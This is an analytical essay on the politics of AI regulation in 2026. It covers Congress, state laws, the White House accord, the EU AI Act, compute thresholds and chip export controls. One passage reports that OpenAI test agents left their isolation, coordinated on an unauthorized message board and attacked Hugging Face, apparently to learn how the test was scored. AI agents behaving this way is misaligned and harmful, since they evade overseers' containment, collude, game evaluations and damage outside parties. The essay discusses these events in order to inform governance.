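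Doctors could escape their cuts more easily than communities could save threatened bases. The doctors all faced the same cut, shared one lobby and could ask for a short postponement each year. A community couldn't save its base without reopening the whole list, which most members of Congress had no reason to do. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new AI models looks more like the doctors' formula, because it would fall repeatedly on a few rich companies, each of which could ask for an exception. A law that let regulators extend the wait but not shorten it would remove some of that pressure, at least until the companies persuaded legislators to change it.

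Canada's pension reform included a trigger as well. If the fund falls short and ministers can't agree on a solution, contributions rise and pensions temporarily stop keeping up with inflation. Nobody has had to use it. Changing the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. This combination has lasted more than 25 years, probably because both the trigger and any attempt to weaken it would hurt several governments at once.

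**Bodies for future generations** speak for people who can't vote yet. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. There is little evidence that they change decisions. For example, the Welsh commissioner opposed a motorway that the government cancelled in 2019, but the First Minister also cited its price.

Stronger bodies have had trouble surviving. In 2001 Israel created a commissioner who could delay bills by asking for time to examine them. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint another. Hungary set up an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy's position four years later. These two cases suggest, though they don't prove, that politicians more easily tolerate a body that can only give advice.

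### The objection to tying successors' hands

All these devices work by making it harder for a later government to do what its voters want. That is a serious objection even when the policy is good, because the people who will live under a rule may know more than those who wrote it, whom they didn't choose.

When Americans debated how long governors' terms should be, defenders of short terms said that frequent elections stopped governors from entrenching themselves and building political machines. Lengthening a term usually required a popular vote, and in about half of the states that eventually did it, voters had rejected the idea at least once before. Those voters weren't necessarily being short-sighted, since a shorter term let them remove a bad governor sooner.

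The objection is weakest against commitments that an ordinary majority can undo. Britain's Parliament can repeal the Climate Change Act at any time, and in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to do so if it won power. While the act is in force, a government that wants to abandon its targets has to say so openly and win a vote. This is a mild restriction, and it may also reduce distrust, since voters can see when a government has broken a promise. A constitutional rule or a treaty that is hard to leave needs a much better justification.

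A government that does nothing can also bind its successors, because no later parliament can take back a dangerous AI model's weights once they are published. If it temporarily restricts publication instead, the next government can lift the restriction. This is a good argument for delaying an irreversible step, but not for fixing the details of AI policy for decades. A limit on training computation can become obsolete within a few years, so committing governments to regular independent review is easier to defend than committing them to a specific limit.

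## Whether public alarm about AI turns into lasting rules

A frightening event can push a government to adopt measures that voters seldom reward at other times. Two older theories of public attention suggest when this happens and how long the effect lasts.

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, soon after Americans became alarmed about pollution. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then something alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. Interest falls once they see how much money or convenience they would have to give up, and attention moves to another issue. Downs expected this mainly with problems that hurt a minority, are caused by something that benefits many people or a powerful few, and soon stop being exciting news. But he noted that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlive it.

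The political scientist John Kingdon asked in 1984 why some proposals become law while similar ones wait for decades. He found that three conditions must hold at the same time: officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and politicians want to act. Such a moment, which Kingdon called a policy window, passes quickly, so people who start drafting a bill after a disaster are usually too late. A focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that puts a neglected problem on the agenda, meets only the first condition.

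If both are right, alarm about AI will lead to lasting rules only if Congress acts before attention moves on. Congress would then pass whatever is ready and acceptable to its leaders, even if that has little to do with what alarmed people.

### The break-in and the September alarm

There were many proposals for governing AI before anything went wrong. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in early June 2026 when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a plan for federal rules, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law.

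In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

The break-in worked as a focusing event in one respect, because it turned a theoretical danger, AI systems escaping a test and cooperating against outsiders, into something that had happened. But the victim was a company that most voters had probably never heard of, and there was no physical damage to film. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler still cited the break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask a federal agency for standards on tracking and controlling AI agents. The most important safety bill, the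 Frontier Act, owed less to the break-in because Obernolte and Trahan took it from their June draft.

The alarm grew in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them.

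House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation and had to keep America's edge over China. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate action, according to Scripps News. But the House had only that week left before members went home to campaign for the November midterms.

### The bill that passed that week

On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to stop data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills. Its lead sponsors, the Republican Gabe Evans and the Democrat Kathy Castor, were in close races, as were many of the Republicans who joined them. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) cites an August survey in which 65% of all respondents and 52% of Republicans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community.

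None of the frontier safety bills got a vote. The table compares the ratepayer bill with three of them, including the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar had announced that month.

| Bill | Who would pay | How soon voters could benefit | How visible the benefit would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Data-centre companies | Within a few years, if states act | A smaller rise in a monthly bill |
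| Frontier Act | Frontier AI developers | When an audit or report prevents harm | Almost invisible if it works |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier AI developers | In an emergency | Visible only in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers, investors and perhaps AI users | When it prevents a catastrophe | Invisible if it works |

The Frontier Act wouldn't require voters to give up anything obvious. It would make the largest AI developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, says in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both large AI developers and safety advocates support disclosure and auditing. So the usual explanation, that politicians avoid imposing immediate burdens, doesn't fit this bill very well. The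 bill lacked a benefit that candidates could describe to voters just before an election.

The ratepayer bill was also much easier to pass. A House committee had approved it 52 to 0 in June, before the break-in. Steelmakers and other heavy electricity users dropped their objections after the committee narrowed the bill to data centres. More than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had already signed a voluntary White House pledge on the same subject. The Frontier Act had not had a hearing.

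The bill required very little. States would have to consider federal standards that make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, but could reject them. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said it did "nothing to meaningfully address" rising costs. The vote of 417 to 3 is good evidence that members wanted to be seen acting on electricity costs before an election, but weaker evidence of how much they would have imposed on anyone.

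### The White House accord

Trump's position changed quickly, at least in public. On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" post, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that name for it.

The text is one page long. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of it, each company promises four layers of control:

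1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

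The accord isn't legally enforceable, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It appoints no government auditor and sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign. The document says only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

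A voluntary promise can still have some effect. American consumer law lets officials pursue companies that deceive the public about their own practices, although promises this general would be hard to enforce that way. Deadlines help more, and the companies accepted some on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date. Anthropic already had outside evaluators working inside the company, so the accord probably matters most for the companies that had done least.

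The accord also let Trump answer the alarm without a new law or any limit on development. It could delay a binding rule if it persuades Congress that the problem is under control, or hasten one if its auditors find serious faults and the public hears about them. But the text doesn't require companies to publish what auditors find. The administration has been secretive about its own reviews too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress could use it to write a law.

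### What Congress did after the election

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. That is a high figure for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections. But the question combined AI with data centres, so the 56% includes people worried about power bills, jobs or the survival of humanity, and perhaps some who want more AI.

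Congress then passed a major law affecting AI before its newly elected members took office. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) cleared the Senate by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later. It directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). This goes well beyond asking states to consider such a requirement.

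Supporters cite an estimate that data centres will contribute about $55 billion to transmission lines over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Spread over roughly 130 million American households, the increase comes to about $27 a household each year, though businesses would share the saving. Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Rhodium Group that the law as a whole will save households $50 to $78 a year by 2040. Much of this benefit is small and far off, but Heinrich, who helped write the law, presented it as "real relief" for people who had asked for lower costs on election day. A distant benefit seems to be less of a political handicap when politicians can link it to voters' monthly electricity bills.

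BAAJA will probably speed up AI rather than slow it. Its main purpose is to get energy and infrastructure projects approved faster, and it limits when and how opponents can challenge them in court. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centres, as quoted in Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) also calls it a major boost for the AI boom.

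This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts. Energy companies and trade unions had wanted faster permits for years, so a proposal and a coalition were ready when voters became angry about data centres. Lawmakers added a response to that anger and passed the whole package. Most Democrats in the House voted against it, some because they wanted to negotiate a better deal once they had the majority. Measures that bind future governments can protect construction as well as limits on it, and one provision here may prove especially durable. According to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, critics object that it stops future administrations from revoking permits that earlier presidents approved.

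The Frontier Act moved more slowly. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Instead, Trahan spent November rewriting the bill. The main dispute is over preemption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's new outline would keep any state law with stronger protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

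The proposal was less ready than it looked in September. Republicans and Democrats agreed on much of what developers should do, but not on whether states could demand more. Companies have much more reason to accept federal duties that replace several sets of state rules than duties that are added to them. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This is the closest the bill comes to a power to halt AI, and it would work only if officials recognised the danger in time.

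*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to help assess incidents and advise Congress on them. House leaders from both parties also backed adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. Reports about how Nvidia's chips reached Chinese companies strengthened that effort, so it is mostly a response to a national security scandal rather than to the September warnings. It also has the advantage of using a bill that Congress passes every year.

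Amodei's second request for regulation, on 30 November, got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Some attention remained, but a company asking for rules was no longer a surprise.

### Public support and campaign money

Most Americans wanted rules for AI well before the events of 2026. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The break-in and the September warnings therefore had few opponents to persuade. They probably did more to make people care about AI when they voted. Support for AI rules may still be shallow, as it can be for other long-term policies.

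The AI industry spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national standard instead of differing state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's frontier safety law. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

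Brockman's position is less contradictory than it may seem, because a person can want limits on the most capable AI and still prefer that Congress set them. But a campaign against state laws leaves a gap if Congress passes no limits of its own, and so far it hasn't passed any.

Political spending doesn't always decide the outcome. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier safety law, won a seat in the House in November. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which much of the industry had wanted. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the industry's trade association asked him to veto it. Campaign spending may have more influence where few voters are watching and nobody has to explain a vote, such as when a committee decides whether to hold a hearing.

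### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws, but Congress has not. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's has been in force since January 2026. The other two take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the June draft in Congress closely followed the state laws.

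These laws are evidence that governments can regulate frontier AI before a disaster, but not that alarm in 2026 produced the rules, because all three had passed their legislatures before the break-in. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener used their report to write a milder bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Kingdon's theory fits this history better than Downs's, since the proposal improved while its supporters waited for another chance.

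The laws are also mild, mostly requiring companies to write things down, publish them and tell officials when something goes wrong. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". A company could obey all three laws and train its next model as fast as before. Reports and audits could still make later limits easier to justify, because officials would have a record of incidents they now learn about only from companies' announcements.

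It is also unclear how long state laws will last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, the state replaced that law with one that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado is the clearest American case of Downs's cycle in AI policy, because the state retreated after companies explained what its law would require of them.

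Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew his frontier AI safety bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back. He opposes a federal rule that would stop states from regulating AI for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as quoted in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A state law that nobody updates could also become outdated in that time.

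### Local votes against data centres

Local voters have gone further than any legislature. On 3 November they voted on 41 measures in ten states to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Capital B reported that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

Downs's conditions help explain why this anger may last longer than fear of superintelligence. Attention fades when a problem doesn't affect most people and stops being news. People get an electricity bill every month, and those who live near a data centre can hear it. Most people who fear a future AI have no such reminder between incidents.

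These votes could slow AI, because frontier training needs large amounts of power in one place. But a company that loses one site can look for another, so the overall delay depends on how quickly it finds one. If a developer needs ten new sites and each rejection delays one by a year, 80% of the planned capacity still arrives on time after two rejections. If towns everywhere reject them, the developer has to build abroad or make do with less capacity. The November measures are much closer to the first case.

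They also do nothing to steer AI, because a town that refuses a data centre treats a dangerous training run the same way as a hospital's image analysis or a video service. Many objections are also negotiable. If a company pays for the grid, uses less water or builds a wall against the noise, some neighbours may drop their opposition even though the AI inside stays the same. BAAJA's rules on who pays could have this effect. People who want to slow AI down for safety therefore can't rely on the campaign against data centres, though it still helps get candidates to talk about AI. William Lawrence, a Democrat, won a House seat in Michigan after opposing local data centres and calling for a pause in AI development.

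### Europe's early law

The European Union had its proposal ready before the public alarm began. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. When ChatGPT made AI a major political subject, negotiators could add duties for general-purpose models to the existing bill. They agreed on a text in December 2023, over late objections from France, Germany and Italy, which feared the rules would hurt their own AI companies. The law entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages.

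| Part of the AI Act | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Took effect on time |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Took effect on time |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Took effect on time |
| Most duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | August 2026 | In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 |
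| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 |

The Commission proposed delays partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But companies had also lobbied hard for more time, and European leaders had become more worried about falling behind the United States and China. This fits Downs's theory well, because the burdens became clearer as each date approached. A law with several starting dates gives its opponents several chances to delay it, much as Congress had a new chance each year to postpone cuts to doctors' fees.

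The rules for frontier models stayed on schedule, so the Commission gained its powers within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had hacked other systems. But the powers may not cover the break-in that made them look most necessary, because it happened during an internal test and the law exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

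Europe still started from a better position because it already had a law that might apply, while members of Congress were considering whether to write one.

### What the alarm has and has not produced

By early December 2026, five months after the break-in, the United States had no federal law requiring frontier developers to test models, report incidents or delay training runs. The alarm had led to a voluntary accord with deadlines, a House caucus and many bills. Anger about electricity had led to a binding law, but it helps data centres get built.

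It is too early to say that Downs's cycle has ended. Pollution, his main example, stayed prominent for years, during which Congress passed major laws on it. More incidents involving AI companies are also likely. If a more serious one occurred, legislators would already have several drafted bills to consider, more than they had in July.

The political obstacle will change in January, when Democrats take over committees from Republicans. Many Democrats promised voters action on AI, although some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special AI panel that would take some of their authority. Trump can still veto whatever they pass. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the 259 Democratic representatives would need 31 Republicans to join them, and the 56 Democratic senators would need 11. Enough Republicans might support audits and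 incident reports, which the accord that Trump signed already asks of companies. There is much less sign that enough would support a law making companies slow down.

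## What a government can physically control

If legislators ordered AI companies to slow down, officials would need something they could find, count and, if necessary, switch off to enforce the order. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, and for engineered pathogens it is synthetic DNA.

### Why chips are a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a scarce input, made by few suppliers, that a government can use to control a technology. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. TSMC relies on a few suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. New chipmaking processes have usually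 taken decades to mature, so a country that loses access can't quickly build a substitute.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of these chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The chips constantly exchange results during training, so developers usually put them close together. A site with 100,000 of them uses roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, which makes it hard to hide.

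A single cluster of a few chips can run a finished AI model, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To stop people using a dangerous model that already exists, a government might therefore have to watch every small group of chips in the world, rather than the limited number of very large buildings it has to watch to stop people training one.

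### How a compute threshold works

The computation in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second, multiplied by the running time in seconds. At 500 trillion useful operations a second for each Nvidia H100 chip, clusters of different sizes would take this long to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold:

| Cluster | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
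|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 2.3 days |
| 10,000 chips | 23 days |
| 760 chips | 10 months |
| 16 chips | 40 years |

A regulator can set one threshold for the total computation in a training run and another for the speed of a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 operations for a run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. A cluster that fast would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours.

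Crossing a trigger could have several consequences. A company might need a licence before it started. Chips might count their own operations and stop at a cap, or need fresh authorisation from time to time to keep working. Auditors could check the records afterwards and fine anyone who had cheated. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these mechanisms, especially those built into hardware, aren't ready to use.

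They prefer computation to tests of a model's abilities because tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. A developer also knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it begins, but can't test the model until it exists. Computation is only a proxy for danger, though, and it becomes a less accurate one over time.

### How fast a threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

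Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations today, and a government sets its limit exactly there. If the computation required falls 3-fold each year, the same ability will take 10^25 / 3^*t* operations after *t* years. A developer could reach it with a tenth of the computation that triggers the rule after about 2.1 years, when 3^*t* = 10. If the requirement falls 60-fold each year, that point would come in just under seven months.

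Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would allow at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites. In a year, those chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of 10^25.

| Annual improvement | Threshold loses a factor of ten | 16 chips could do the job in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 11 months |

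A limit on computation could give governments several more years or less than one, and nobody knows which. Past rates of improvement in AI methods may be a poor guide to future rates. A halt would probably slow improvement, because researchers test new methods by running experiments on large numbers of chips, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

Governments could keep lowering the limit. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without a full new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would lower the limit whenever a model matched an earlier level of performance with less computation. That works for gradual progress, but the panel would learn of a more efficient method only after someone had used it, and a model trained with it might already be dangerous. A large safety margin would help, but it would also bring more harmless work under the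 rule, and each further cut would reach smaller companies and eventually universities.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and a limit on training computation doesn't restrict this. And they are learning to train one model across several distant sites, each of which might be too small to attract attention.

### How governments could lose the option

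Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced Scher and colleagues' agreement, and takes that agreement as the model of what a government might one day want to do. *The Closing Window* doesn't try to prove that governments should restrain AI now. It asks what could make restraint impossible if they later decided they needed it, and describes 15 ways to lose the option. Barnett judges how hard each would be to undo:

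| What governments lose | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips | Existing chips spread too widely to track; new factories escape tracking | |
| Useful thresholds | | Training spreads across small sites; limits on research fail | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less computation |
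| A world without dangerous models | | | Someone builds one, releases one, or releases one that can survive by itself |
| Political support | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries | |

Only the losses that involve knowledge are permanent. A government can win back political support or repair a monitoring system, but it can't take back a model or make researchers forget an efficient algorithm. Even a developer that deleted a model would have trouble proving it, because training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

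Some of the losses also cause others. If governments can't find existing chips, better algorithms become more dangerous, because there is more hidden hardware to run them on. If someone builds a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. That would require much more intrusive inspections, which states would be more likely to refuse.

The ratings are informed judgements, and some are debatable. Barnett counts AI companies' political influence as reversible, but rich industries have often kept their influence for decades. Hidden chips may be less permanent than they look, because chips wear out and newer ones soon outperform them.

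The definition of a dangerous model matters more. Barnett includes any model that could substantially help build one capable of catastrophe. Amodei says AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer of 2026. If that help counts as substantial, one of the permanent losses may already have happened, and a plan that only restricts training is out of date. Governments may still be able to control such models, because the most capable ones still run mostly on chips their developers own or rent, where officials could monitor them. But that would take a larger and more intrusive system than the one Barnett hopes to preserve.

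Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require companies to report their models' abilities, and begin talks with rivals. These steps would be a small burden compared with a halt, though small buyers might find them harder to bear, because Barnett would limit direct sales to them and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. A university that rents also has less privacy than one that owns its machines.

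The same equipment would serve a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI, because it would still need to know who was training what. So people who disagree about a halt could support much of the list. The equipment would matter less to a government that relied mainly on liability or on companies' own reports. Barnett also warns that nobody will recognise the point of no return when it comes. That is a fair reason to act early, but it is hard to say how early, because a government could hear the same argument every year with no way to tell whether it was true yet.

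### Export controls on chips

American export controls are the largest real attempt to use chips as a chokepoint. They are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, not to make AI safer, but they test whether a government can control where chips go.

US policy on exporting advanced chips to China has changed direction several times, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* and the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recount.

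| Date | What the United States did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Caught chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announced a worldwide licence requirement | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Announced a ban on Nvidia's less powerful H20 chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Dropped the worldwide requirement days before it took effect | Looser |
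| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the stronger H200 for 25% | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The administration argued for selling on economic and strategic grounds. If Chinese companies bought from Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would earn less money to improve their own products. China's government saw the same risk and discouraged purchases to protect its industry.

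Even so, between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October and then stopped all shipments, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

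For years, US export rules covered chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such rentals supply 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they supply about a fifth of the total, but a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models.

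A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the processing power of about 760 H100s. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts renting to Chinese companies. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

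The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips has gaps. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next short video, and officials would find it hard to verify what the chips were being used for. Its legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had asked Congress for a law to change that.

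**Smuggling.** The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips supply another 22%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology.

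The United States had eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025 and should have 20 by the end of 2026. In December 2025, one of the officers visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's servers and, according to an indictment, saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. Mint reports that some people in the industry expect the new rule to encourage smuggling, because small companies that served only Chinese customers may now find it more profitable to send them the chips.

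Better tracking is possible. Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is operating in, and announced on 30 November that it had deployed it. The company opposed a bill that would make such checks compulsory.

All this makes Chinese computing power hard to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but its author doubts the figure is accurate to much better than a factor of ten. If a fifth of that total were smuggled, that would be the equivalent of 560,000 H100s, enough for several frontier training runs. Many of the smuggled chips probably sit in ordinary Chinese data centres, out of Washington's sight. So although this looks like the loss of tracking that Barnett fears, China could still find the chips if it wanted to keep an agreement.

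### What the controls did to Chinese AI

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. That lag is small for such a large gap in computing power. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power and equally good methods would take about two and a half years to match the rival's current model. If they improve 60-fold a year, it would take about eight months.

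This comparison is rough because total computing power isn't the same as the amount used for one model. Chinese developers have also improved their models by training them on the outputs of better American ones, a method called distillation that chip controls don't stop. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that each new American model copied this way gives Chinese AI a lasting gain. Several Chinese companies also let anyone download their best models, so an ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards may be freely available about half a year later.

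The November rule may hurt more. ChinaTalk's model suggests that, by the end of 2028, each tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule cuts off would delay the computation available for frontier training by a little over a month. Cutting off half would delay it by five or six months. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model, expected in November, is behind schedule and may not appear until early 2027 or later. Lin also reports that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Smaller laboratories lack the stockpiles and other income that large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have.

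The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually remove the chokepoint. A country cut off from imports can make nearly all of its own chips and still have few of them, so two forecasts that appear to conflict could both be right. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the bank UBS that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's Chinese supplier of advanced chips still can't make the most advanced kind, and only a fifth of the fast memory from China's main producer is usable.

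On this evidence, chip controls can delay a determined rival by months, and perhaps by a year or more, even when the government enforcing them keeps changing its policy. They are much less effective at slowing AI as a whole. Mint expects American companies to take over many of the chips that Chinese customers must give up in Southeast Asia, so the November rule could speed up the companies at the frontier while slowing those behind.

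The Commerce Department delayed the rental rule until a scandal over diverted Nvidia chips put the department under pressure. The Treasury and the National Security Council then directed the drafting, and within about a week the rule's supporters were doubting that Commerce would enforce it.

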